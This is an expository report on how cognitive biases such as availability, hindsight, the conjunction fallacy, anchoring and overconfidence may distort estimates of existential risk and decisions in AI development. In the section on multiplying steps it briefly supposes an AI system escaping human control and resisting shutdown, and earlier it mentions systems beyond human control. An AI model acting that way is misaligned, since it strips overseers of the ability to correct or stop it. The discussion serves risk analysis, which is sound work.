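# Cognitive biases in decisions about existential risk and AI development

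## What cognitive biases are and how they came to be applied to existential risk

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard, such as probability theory or the facts. If a hundred people guess the number of beans in a jar, their guesses show a bias when nearly all of them are too low, but not when the errors cancel out. Psychologists trace many biases to heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that usually give a good enough answer but sometimes lead to a predictable error.

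Since 2006, a small literature has applied this research to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Its writers argue that ordinary cognitive biases lead officials, scientists and engineers to misjudge threats to humanity's survival. Later work focuses on AI and on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value.

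In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers catastrophes that people survive, and the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example. Nobody has observed human extinction or a permanent catastrophe of this kind, which makes errors about them hard to detect.

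People's misjudgment of letter frequency is a much-used example of a cognitive bias. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) is more often the first or the third letter in English words of three or more letters. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 people favored first place for most of the letters. The median estimate was that each letter appears twice as often in first place as in third. Words come to mind more easily by their first letter ("rope") than by their third ("park"), and people apparently take ease of recall as a sign of frequency. Tversky and Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic. In another version of the experiment, they paid people for accuracy, with no effect. They did not think the shortcut foolish, since frequent things are generally easier to recall than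 rare ones.

### A bias needs a standard

Anyone can settle the letter question by counting. *Rationality and the illusion of choice* points out that memory experiments also have a clear right answer, since a word either was on the list or was not. Many questions about judgment have no such check. Researchers who study reasoning and decisions therefore need a normative theory, an account of what a good answer would be, before they can call any answer an error. They take that theory from outside psychology, usually from mathematics or economics.

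*The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (Baron, 2012) sets out the usual standards for evaluating judgments. The standard for a quantity, such as the population of a city, is the right answer. Two common tests for probabilities are calibration and coherence. Calibration compares stated confidence with results, so 80 percent of the things a person rates as 80 percent likely should turn out true. Coherence compares a person's judgments with each other. Someone who gives one competitor a 0.6 chance of winning and a rival a 0.7 chance has made an error whoever wins, because the two chances add up to more than 1.

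Decisions are harder to grade because the right choice usually depends on what the person values, so researchers look for inconsistency. One simple principle is dominance, which says that a person should choose option A over option B if A is better in some respects and worse in none. A more demanding one is expected utility theory, under which a person weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total.

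Judgments about existential risk can be tested for bias by the same standards as other judgments: factual answers should be correct, probabilities should be calibrated and coherent, and valuations and choices should be consistent. Calibration can be only partly checked, because a forecaster who gives extinction a 10 percent chance this century will never have a record of such centuries to score that figure against. A critic who calls the forecast biased must therefore show that the forecaster's probabilities are incoherent, or show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated on other subjects and assume that the same fault affects this forecast.

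Some philosophers think the definition is too broad. Thomas Kelly's 2022 book *Bias* also treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, and a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises counterexamples, some of them Kelly's own. A person may make the same mistake in long division every time, or a basketball referee may misapply one rule in the same way against both teams. In ordinary speech, these people would be called incompetent rather than biased, because they favor nobody. The objection counts against a theory of the everyday word, but psychologists use "cognitive bias" more broadly. In their sense, which this report uses, a person can have a bias without having a motive or favoring anyone.

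### How the subject arose

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) was the first extended treatment of the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote it for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume that Bostrom co-edited. He argues that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, and even reckless or greedy people need it to go on existing, so "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake". Research on reproducible mistakes therefore bears directly on survival.

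Yudkowsky illustrated the point with an imaginary explosive, Substance P, which could wreck the planet if a strong enough radio signal reached it. An analyst asks the world's leading expert how strong the signal must be. The expert answers about 4,000 terawatts and, when questioned further, is 99 percent confident that the threshold is above 500 terawatts and 99 percent confident that it is below 80,000. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early landmark in estimating the probability of nuclear accidents, used this procedure. Experiments indicate that people who start from a best guess and work outward stop too soon, which makes their bounds too narrow. The error in the story comes from the order of the questions and the expert's overconfidence, not from carelessness or ignorance about Substance P.

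The chapter covers ten topics, from availability to the failure of bystanders to act in an emergency. For most of them, Yudkowsky reported laboratory findings and then suggested how the same error might appear in thinking about extinction. For instance, he described how availability affects people's judgments about the frequency of letters, causes of death and floods, then suggested that people may underrate extinction because humanity has never been through one. Bostrom had earlier proposed a "good-story bias" in thinking about the future, and Yudkowsky added some personal observations, but he acknowledged that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed and wrote that "there should be." He also cautioned readers against looking for these biases mainly in their opponents.

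In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch applied the argument to AI developers. Critch's draft of a long paper on AI and human survival included an overview of biases that might lead developers to miss that a system was beyond human control, or to trust wrongly that it was safe. A prospective coauthor asked Critch to remove the overview, saying that academic AI researchers would know too little cognitive science to follow it. Critch did so, but the coauthor left the project anyway. Critch published the passage only after May 2023, when a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI had made the subject easier to raise. Critch recalled that in 2018 academics had avoided acknowledging such risks for fear of looking weird.

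The broadest survey so far is *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025), by two cognitive scientists at Carleton University. It extends Yudkowsky's list and adds possible remedies. Roy-Stang and Davies started with reviews of bias in project management and in organizational change, a consultancy's online catalogue, and Yudkowsky's chapter. They picked the biases that seemed to them relevant to alignment, then dropped any for which the evidence looked weak or they couldn't think of a meaningful AI example.

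That method makes the survey a good source of hypotheses but a poor guide to which biases matter most. Researchers have named more than 200 biases, as Roy-Stang and Davies note, and have no agreed way to classify them. The same bias may go by several names, and psychologists often cannot say which mental process produces which error. Any selection therefore depends heavily on who makes it. In the survey, a bias counts as relevant if Roy-Stang and Davies could think of a plausible example, which is an easy test to meet.

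### What an argument from bias has to show

Going from a laboratory finding to a conclusion about existential risk takes several steps, which writers on the subject often leave unstated. Someone who argues that a bias is distorting decisions about extinction or AI has to establish five things:

1. The bias is real, and other researchers who repeat the experiment find it again.
2. It affects the people in question on the task in question: a minister weighing a treaty, say, or an engineer judging a test result.
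3. It pushes their judgment in a known direction.
4. The push is large enough to change a decision.
5. Nothing downstream, such as a colleague's review or a regulator's veto, corrects the error.

This chain is the test for every bias discussed below, and it is demanding. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true given that the claims before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three.

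In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky assured doubtful readers that researchers had already tried the obvious variations on these experiments and found the results robust. By 2018 that assurance was no longer safe, because psychologists had repeated many well-known experiments and failed to get the original results, an episode now known as the replication crisis. One cause is that effects in psychology are typically small, and many studies have too few participants to detect them reliably. Such a study tends to reach statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect, so the published figure is too large and the next team finds a smaller effect or none. *Morpheme Position Coding in Reading Development* describes this danger, which its authors encountered when they failed to reproduce one of their own results about how young readers process words.

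Some classic findings on judgment and choice have replicated better than others. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a 2025 replication, repeated several decision problems that Tversky and Kahneman had devised in the 1980s. As in the original, people avoided risk more often when they stood to gain (84 percent) than when they stood to lose (56 percent). They were also more willing to buy a ticket after losing $10 in cash (90 percent) than to replace a lost ticket (77 percent). But the replication found no good evidence that people will go further out of their way to save $5 on a $15 purchase than on a $125 one. Only 11 percent would spend twenty minutes to save $5 on the cheaper purchase and 7 percent on the more expensive one, a difference that chance could explain.

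Other effects have replicated, but at a smaller size. The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. In its best-known test, participants read about Linda, a woman concerned with social justice. In the original experiment, 85 percent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Roy-Stang and Davies cite a replication in which 58 percent made the error, which fell to 33 percent when the experimenters offered a modest reward for the right answer.

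Even the evidence from the letter R example is weaker than its place in the textbooks suggests. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, found only one published replication, and it was a single page long. They also discussed the objection that Tversky and Kahneman deliberately chose five consonants that are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, although 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common in first place. A participant who knew only that most consonants are more common in first place would sensibly answer "first" and be wrong about all five.

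Sedlmeier and colleagues then ran their own studies in German, with more letters, comparing first position with second. To measure availability directly, they gave students ten seconds to write down words with a given letter in a given position. For every letter, students typically produced at least as many words with it in first place as in second. If people judged frequency by ease of recall, they should therefore have favored first place for all or nearly all letters. Instead, their estimates closely followed the real order of frequencies, though they rated rare cases too high and common ones too low. The language and positions differ from the original, so this does not show that the 1973 result was a fluke, but it does cast doubt on the usual conclusion that people judge how common letters are by how easily words come to mind.

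Critch responded to the crisis by including only effects that looked robust. The draft cited a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of 53 experiments on the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over an outcome, and another of 208 experiments on the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. This filter is sensible but incomplete. A meta-analysis includes only the studies researchers can find, so the pooled effect comes out too large where journals prefer positive results. It also supports only the claim that the effect exists.

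Separate evidence is needed to show that the effect occurs in a particular group on a particular task. Yudkowsky argued that high stakes do not prevent bias, because people in these experiments do not know how to do better. He cited a study in China in which offering participants the equivalent of three months' salary did not eliminate the bias. In the Linda replication, however, a small reward removed a good part of the error, which suggests that incentives can reduce bias. Knowledge of the subject can matter more. In one study that Yudkowsky describes, financial analysts judged unfamiliar stocks by a general good or bad feeling, so a stock they liked seemed both safer and more profitable. With familiar stocks, they expected higher returns from riskier shares, as economic theory predicts. A new technology is more like an unfamiliar stock, but this is an argument by analogy, and the study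 did not test people who work on new technologies.

The weakest part of applying a bias to existential risk is often predicting which way it will push people's estimates. Availability bias might make people underrate the risk of extinction, since they can recall no case of it. Roy-Stang and Davies observe that it might equally make people overrate the danger from AI if they see enough headlines about doom, or underrate it if companies keep repeating that their products are safe. Because the bias could push either way, knowing that people have it is not enough to determine whether current estimates are too high or too low.

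Few experiments test whether a bias changes a decision. A 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski did so for hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Participants considered a city that had decided not to hire a watcher for its drawbridge, and were told to find it negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Among those who knew only what the city had known, 76 percent thought a flood too unlikely to call for precautions. Among those who also learned that a flood had followed, 57 percent found the city negligent. In a third group, who learned of the flood but were told to avoid hindsight, 56 percent still found negligence. Hindsight thus made participants more likely to find the city negligent, and the instruction made little difference, although real courts have other safeguards, including appeal. In 2025 Roy-Stang and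 Davies were still calling for practical research of this kind in the field, at the government agencies, companies and safety organizations that make decisions about AI.

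## Estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe

People estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened usually start from similar events that come to mind. They may then consult the historical record, work out what would have to go wrong, and settle on a number with a range around it. Psychologists have documented errors at each stage, though mostly in judgments about ordinary matters such as illness, floods and small bets.

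### Remembered dangers

People often judge how common a danger is by how easily examples come to mind. This availability heuristic can distort judgments of risk because news and personal experience are uneven samples of danger. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people estimated that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also wrongly ranked homicide above diabetes and stomach cancer as a cause of death. A follow-up study counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors correlated strongly with the papers' selective reporting (.85 and .89).

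People in the 1978 study also overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. That pattern alone is weak evidence for availability, because people who are unsure of the figures tend to guess toward the middle, which produces the same errors. The match between people's errors and newspaper coverage is better evidence, though a correlation cannot prove that reading newspapers caused the errors.

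The tendency to overrate rare dangers may not extend to unprecedented catastrophes. All the causes in the study had killed people and could appear in the news, whereas a catastrophe without precedent has no victims to report. Research on flood plains comes closer to that case. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates suggested that people who live on flood plains underreact because they cannot picture floods that have never occurred. The floods they had recently lived through seemed to set an upper limit on the loss they worried about. Later researchers reported that dams and levees can increase the average yearly loss. They prevent the frequent small floods, so people take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through does much more damage.

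Yudkowsky concludes from the flood research that people treat small hazards as the upper limit of what can happen, rather than as a sign that larger ones are possible. The research has the advantage of concerning real property and real losses, but a failure of imagination may not explain all of the behavior. Yudkowsky also mentions that people refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidized prices, but some of them may expect the government to pay for repairs. The research is also only about floods, so applying it to extinction relies on an analogy.

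Roy-Stang and Davies suggest how the same ceiling might appear in AI development. A team that knows of some obvious harms in a product may aim to fix those before launch and never set a safety goal broad enough to catch other kinds of harm. They offer this as a plausible example and report no study of such teams.

### Learning about rare events from experience

In most laboratory studies of risky choice, people read a description of each option, such as an 80 percent chance of winning $4, and tend to choose as if small probabilities were larger than stated. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) found the reverse when people learned the probabilities for themselves. In the study, 100 students at the Technion in Israel each made three choices between pairs of gambles. One group read the odds. The other group saw two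 buttons and could press each one as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for real money.

In one problem, which resembles a decision about a disaster, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who had read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who had sampled the buttons.

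Small samples are one cause. The typical student pressed the two buttons only 15 times in total before choosing, and a small sample is more likely to contain too few instances of a rare event than too many. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a source that produces an event 10 percent of the time, 392 will see it less often than the expected two times and 323 will see it more often. In their experiment, 78 percent of students in the sampling group saw the rare outcome less often than expected.

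Researchers disagree about whether sampling error fully explains the discrepancy. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that it does, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the underweighting goes further. If Fox and Hadar are right, the students reasoned soundly from poor information. Either way, personal experience is poor evidence about very rare events. Someone exposed to a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year has a 95 percent chance of never experiencing the event in a fifty-year career.

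Hertwig and colleagues give the example of parents who read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine. Their doctor knows the same statistic but also remembers many children who had no reaction, and so may give the risk less weight than they do. An engineer who has released many AI systems without serious harm is somewhat like the doctor, and an official reading a report about the chance of a disaster is somewhat like the parents. If the comparison holds, the engineer and the official could disagree about a risk even when they accept the same figure for it.

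Extinction is the extreme case of an unprecedented catastrophe. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) point out that anyone thinking about its probability is alive and so has never experienced it. They cite a review of research on natural hazards which found that personal experience strongly affects how risky people think a hazard is, while its actual likelihood has little effect. This would lead people to underrate the risk of extinction. But they also review experiments in which people gave extreme outcomes too much weight, which would lead people to overrate it. Since the evidence pointed both ways, Maier and colleagues tested people's choices with a gambling game in which one outcome ended all further winnings. Players were too cautious when that outcome let them keep what they had already won, but not when it took that away as well. Because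 players knew the odds, the game did not show whether people overrate or underrate the probability of extinction.

### Hindsight

People who know how a historical event turned out tend to judge that outcome to have been more likely. In a 1975 study that Yudkowsky describes, students read about an unfamiliar conflict of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas. They then gave the probability they would have assigned to each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group was not told the result, and each of the other four was told that a different outcome had occurred. For every outcome, the group told that it had happened gave it a substantially higher probability than any other group did.

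The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff explained why hindsight bias might make forecasts worse. People use history to test their picture of how the world works. If past events look predictable in retrospect, people find too little reason to change that picture, and they expect the future to be about as predictable as the past appears to have been.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included two Nobel laureates in economics. The fund had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own capital. In 1998 markets moved in a way that its model, built from historical data, had given a negligible probability, and the fund lost more than $500 million in a single day. The founders later called the market conditions a "ten-sigma event", meaning ten standard deviations from the average. Such an event should practically never happen, so it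 is more likely that the model was wrong.

A long run of good results can conceal a bad bet. Yudkowsky imagines an investment that earns $10 with 98 percent probability and loses $1,000 with 2 percent probability. It loses $10.20 per round on average, yet an investor has an even chance of winning the first 34 rounds.

The evidence for hindsight bias is stronger than the evidence that it affects forecasts. The Gurkha study measured what students thought about the past. Fischhoff only argues that the bias also affects how people judge the future, and Yudkowsky's hedge fund example cannot confirm this, because he picked the fund for its collapse. The argument implies that people leave too little room for surprises, good or bad, not that they underrate catastrophe in particular.

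Hindsight can also distort estimates of the cost of prevention. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investigators traced the accident to a rubber seal called an O-ring, which had lost its flexibility in the cold. There had been warning signs, but as Yudkowsky observes, NASA did not know in advance which warning mattered. To prevent the accident, it would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious. That would have cost much more than acting on the O-ring warnings alone, which is all that seems necessary in retrospect.

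### Survival as evidence

Even a person with a perfect memory and no hindsight bias would find no human extinction in the historical record. Some writers think this makes the record a poor guide to the risk, because observers can exist only where no extinction has happened. If there were many planets like Earth, some very dangerous and some very safe, people on any of them who examined their past would find that nothing had wiped them out. Given that observers exist, a record without extinction is equally likely whether the risk is high or low, so it cannot help them tell which kind of planet they live on.

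Some people have feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue that the Earth's survival for billions of years is not reassuring, because observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Statisticians call this a selection effect, in which the way data reach the observer determines what the data look like. Tegmark and Bostrom propose a way to put an upper bound on the probable rate of cosmic catastrophes without relying on the Earth's survival as evidence.

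Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, put numbers on the effect. Let P be the probability that a huge volcanic eruption occurs in some period, and Q the probability that humanity survives if it does. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the probability that an eruption occurred, given that people now exist, is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

In their example, the probability of an eruption (P) is 0.5 and the probability that people survive one (Q) is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those and on all 500 of the others. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their past, so the survivors would underestimate the true probability of 50 percent by a factor of 5.5.

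The factor grows without limit as the catastrophe becomes more lethal. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. They apply the argument to hazards whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts, giant eruptions and nearby exploding stars. Other evidence can avoid this problem. For example, astronomers can search for asteroids directly and estimate the chance of a close encounter with another star from what they know of the solar neighborhood.

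In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the correction is a mistake. He accepts that survivors will tend to have seen fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence of safety, because people are much more likely to last a long time on a safe planet than on a dangerous one. In his analysis the two effects cancel out, and with a long enough record people should believe that the true rate is close to the rate they observe.

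Suppose, for example, that people look back over eleven periods of the same volcano's history and find one eruption. We can compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period with the hypothesis that it is 1 in 11.

- If people survived, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the high rate as at the low one. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues emphasize.
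- Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely at the low rate as at the high one.

The combined evidence favors the low rate by about 70 to 1. Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, in which people given new evidence forget how probable something was beforehand. For example, a negative medical test counts against a disease, but a patient who was very likely to have the disease before the test may still be likely to have it afterward.

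To answer the objection that people could not have observed anything but survival, Thomas imagines a Martian who has studied the Earth and would exist whatever happened there. She could have found the Earth dead, so its survival should persuade her that the risk is low. A human who knows all the same facts about both planets has only one extra piece of knowledge, "I am the human", which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. Thomas concludes that the human and the Martian should make the same estimate.

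The two sides disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence or must take it for granted. Thomas's reply seems stronger on the volcano example, because the factor of 5.5 leaves out the evidence that survival already provides. But the reply assumes that ordinary reasoning about chance still applies when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist, and Thomas expects others to dispute this. The disagreement also has little bearing on new technology, because it concerns how to interpret a long natural record, and a newly invented technology has no such record.

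### Combining several events

Without a record of similar catastrophes, a forecaster has to break the catastrophe down into events that can be judged separately and then combine their probabilities. If several independent events must all happen, the forecaster multiplies their probabilities. For example, seven events that each have a 90 percent chance will all happen with probability 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If any one event is enough, the forecaster subtracts the probability that none will happen from 1. At least one of seven independent events that each have a 10 percent chance will happen with probability 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52.

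The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel used bets on colored marbles to test how people judge the combined probability of several events. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red (a probability of 0.48) than on a single draw from a bag that was half red (0.50). They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red (0.52). Both times they picked the less likely event, though the difference was only about two percentage points. The usual explanation is that people start from the figure in front of them, 90 or 10 percent, and do not adjust it enough.

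This error makes plans look too likely to succeed, since a plan usually needs many things to go right, and makes complex systems look too reliable, since a nuclear reactor can fail if any essential part does. Yudkowsky argues that extinction is like reactor failure because it could come from any of several causes, including some that nobody has thought of, so people will tend to underestimate the total probability. However, Bar-Hillel's participants were given the separate probabilities. Someone who names a figure for extinction this century may not be combining probabilities at all, and we can't tell from the experiment which way that person will err.

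### Detailed stories

The conjunction fallacy makes a detailed story seem more probable than a vague one. Adding a detail cannot raise the probability of a story, because every case in which Linda is a feminist bank teller is also a case in which she is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, explained the error by representativeness, the tendency to judge probability by how well something fits a mental picture. The description of Linda fits a feminist much better than a bank teller. This is still the textbook explanation, although some later experiments count against it.

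They also tested professional forecasters. The 115 participants, most of whom worked as analysts, were attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion followed by the suspension. Adding a plausible cause more than tripled the estimate, when it should have lowered it.

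The conjunction experiment with forecasters is the most relevant to existential risk, because it asked professionals to judge an unprecedented political crisis. Each forecaster saw only the shorter or the longer version of the scenario, so none knowingly contradicted themselves. This makes the test more realistic, since analysts seldom have both versions in front of them at work. In another study, doctors did see both versions. They ranked possible symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lung, and on average 91 percent rated an unlikely symptom as less probable than the same symptom together with a typical one.

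The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others have objected that the problem lies in the wording. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean "plausible", and a person who takes it that way has not made a mathematical error. Questions about frequencies do not have this ambiguity, and people make fewer errors on them. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of participants gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25 percent did so.

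Wording cannot explain all of the results, though. "What percentage" is already a question about frequency, and most people still got it wrong. In another test, whose instructions did not use the word "probability," participants bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. They could win $25 if a sequence they chose came up somewhere in 20 rolls. Of those playing for real money, 65 percent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, even though the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't come up without it.

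How often people commit the conjunction fallacy depends heavily on the conditions. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010), the Linda replication with the 58 percent error rate, reports that errors fell with a small reward and fell dramatically when participants could consult one another. Charness, Karni and Levin doubt that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions. Forecasts of extinction may be more prone to it because no one can collect a reward for getting them right, though forecasters can consult their colleagues.

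The conjunction fallacy can make detailed stories of existential catastrophe seem more likely than they are. A scenario in which a named country builds a particular weapon and uses it in a particular war may seem more likely than "some technology causes a catastrophe", and may attract more money for defense. In a 1993 study, business students due to travel to Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance that covered the entire trip. Yudkowsky worries that governments will likewise pay to block one vivid threat and neglect measures that would help against many.

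Detailed reassurances have the same flaw. Suppose someone argues that a technology is safe because regulators will inspect it, companies will obey them, tests will reveal any fault, engineers will repair it, and no rival will neglect safety. If safety needs all five, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is only 59 percent. Yet each added safeguard makes the argument sound more complete. A listener can ask whether any one safeguard would be enough alone, in which case adding more reduces the risk, or whether safety needs them all.

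People who know about the conjunction fallacy can fall into the opposite error. A skeptic might list ten steps between today and an AI catastrophe, give each a 50 percent chance, multiply them, and announce that the risk is about 1 in 1,000. Writers on the subject call this the multiple-stage fallacy. It can go wrong in three ways:

- **The steps may not be independent.** Each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened. An AI system capable enough to escape human control, for example, is also more likely to be able to resist a shutdown. If each of the ten steps has a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, the answer is 35 percent rather than 0.1 percent.
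- **There may be other routes.** Multiplication gives the probability of one path to the catastrophe, and the total risk includes all the others.
- **The number of steps is arbitrary.** Anyone can split one step into three. A person who is reluctant to give any step a probability close to 1 will then get a lower answer just by making a longer list.

Multiplying is still worth doing despite these faults. Each of them is a mistake in what the skeptic multiplied, and writing the steps down lets other people find it. The alternative is to rely on an overall impression, which is where the conjunction fallacy causes the most errors. Tversky and Kahneman thought that breaking a judgment down and calculating gives some protection against such errors. One check is to apply the method to the good outcome too. If ten steps to catastrophe and ten steps to safety both come out at 1 in 1,000, at least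 one of the estimates is wrong, because one of the two outcomes has to happen.

### Starting points and ranges

Seeing a number can shift a person's later estimate toward it, an effect called anchoring. In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked them whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it landed on, and what they thought the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among people who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

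Anchors can also come from a person's own thinking. In one experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. Those shown 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, while those shown 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave 2,250. They had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then guessed upward. The correct answer is 40,320, so neither group adjusted its estimate nearly enough.

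Estimates of existential risk are open to anchoring because there are few facts to correct them. The first figure a committee hears, whether 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, could shape every later one, and films may supply vaguer anchors. Anchoring can raise or lower estimates, depending on which number came first.

The final step is to say how certain the estimate is, and people make very large errors here. In a study by Alpert and Raiffa, which Yudkowsky describes, participants gave ranges for quantities such as total US egg production, and were supposed to be 98 percent sure that each range contained the true value. About 20 of 1,000 true values should have fallen outside these ranges, but 426 (42.6 percent) did. Other participants gave ranges from an "astonishingly low" figure to an "astonishingly high" one, and the true value still fell outside 38 percent of the time. Training reduced the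 problem but did not remove it.

Specialists have also done badly on questions in their own fields. In 1976, researchers asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range with a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

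People who are extremely confident are wrong far more often than their stated odds imply. In a 1977 study, people judged which of two causes of death was more frequent and gave odds that they were right. They were right 73 percent of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90 percent of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. Yudkowsky suggests treating an expert's "million to one" as closer to twenty to one, unless it comes from solid statistics or a well-tested model. For example, a lottery company can correctly calculate that a ticket has one chance in 100 million, because it knows exactly how the lottery works.

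Even a careful calculation can rest on an incomplete model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The test produced 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The stated probability of a disaster should therefore include the chance that the model behind it is wrong. When the calculated probability is very small, that chance may account for most of the risk.

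Overconfidence can make people feel too threatened as well as too safe. Someone who is 99 percent sure that AI will destroy humanity may be as badly calibrated as someone equally sure that it won't. Narrow estimated ranges are most dangerous when the harm lies at one end, as with Substance P, the imaginary explosive that a radio signal could set off. The expert started from a best guess of 4,000 terawatts and would tend to move down only until the numbers began to sound implausible, so may have stopped too soon at 500. When the interviewer asked about 10 terawatts, the expert called it "impossible".

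The way a question is asked can change the probabilities people give. In an experiment with 24 quantities, such as the distance by air from New Delhi to Beijing, one group named a low value that they thought had a 10 percent chance of being too high, and a high value that they thought had a 10 percent chance of being too low. The truth fell beyond these values 24 percent of the time for each 10 percent chance they gave. A second group was given the first group's values and estimated the odds that the truth lay beyond them. This group was somewhat too cautious, giving an average chance of 34 percent to events that happened 26 percent of the time.

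An interviewer could question the expert on Substance P in the same way, asking for the chance that 10, 100 or 500 terawatts would be enough to set it off before asking for a best guess. The answers might err toward caution, which is safer here than erring the other way. If the expert's original range were as unreliable as those in Alpert and Raiffa's study, the true threshold would lie outside it about two times in five. If the threshold were below 500 terawatts, a transmitter working within the supposed safe limit could set off the explosive.

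## Judging how bad extinction would be

How much a risk matters depends on how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be. People often put almost the same value on a large harm as on one ten or a hundred times larger, an error called scope neglect. Extinction also raises an ethical question, because people disagree about whether it would be bad only for those it killed or also because nobody would live after them.

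### Scope neglect

Much of the evidence comes from contingent valuation, a survey method economists use to put a price on things nobody sells, such as a clean lake. In a 1992 study, Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

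Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade describe several similar results in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions* (1999). Residents of four western US states would pay only 28 percent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect one. British respondents offered 29 percent more for a road-safety program that would prevent three times as many injuries. In a laboratory experiment, a tenfold increase in the number of human lives saved made no difference.

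People would pay more when the harm grows enough. In an unpublished study of chlorinated drinking water, the risk rose by a factor of about 600, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, but the amount people would pay to reduce it rose only by a factor of four, from $3.78 to $15.23.

Some economists have defended such answers as rational. People may be unable to afford more, or they may care less about a second clean lake once they have the first. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the sums are too small to strain anyone's budget. They add that Toronto residents would pay little more to clean all the polluted lakes in Ontario than to clean those in one region, so a government that accepted the second explanation could satisfy the public by cleaning only a few lakes.

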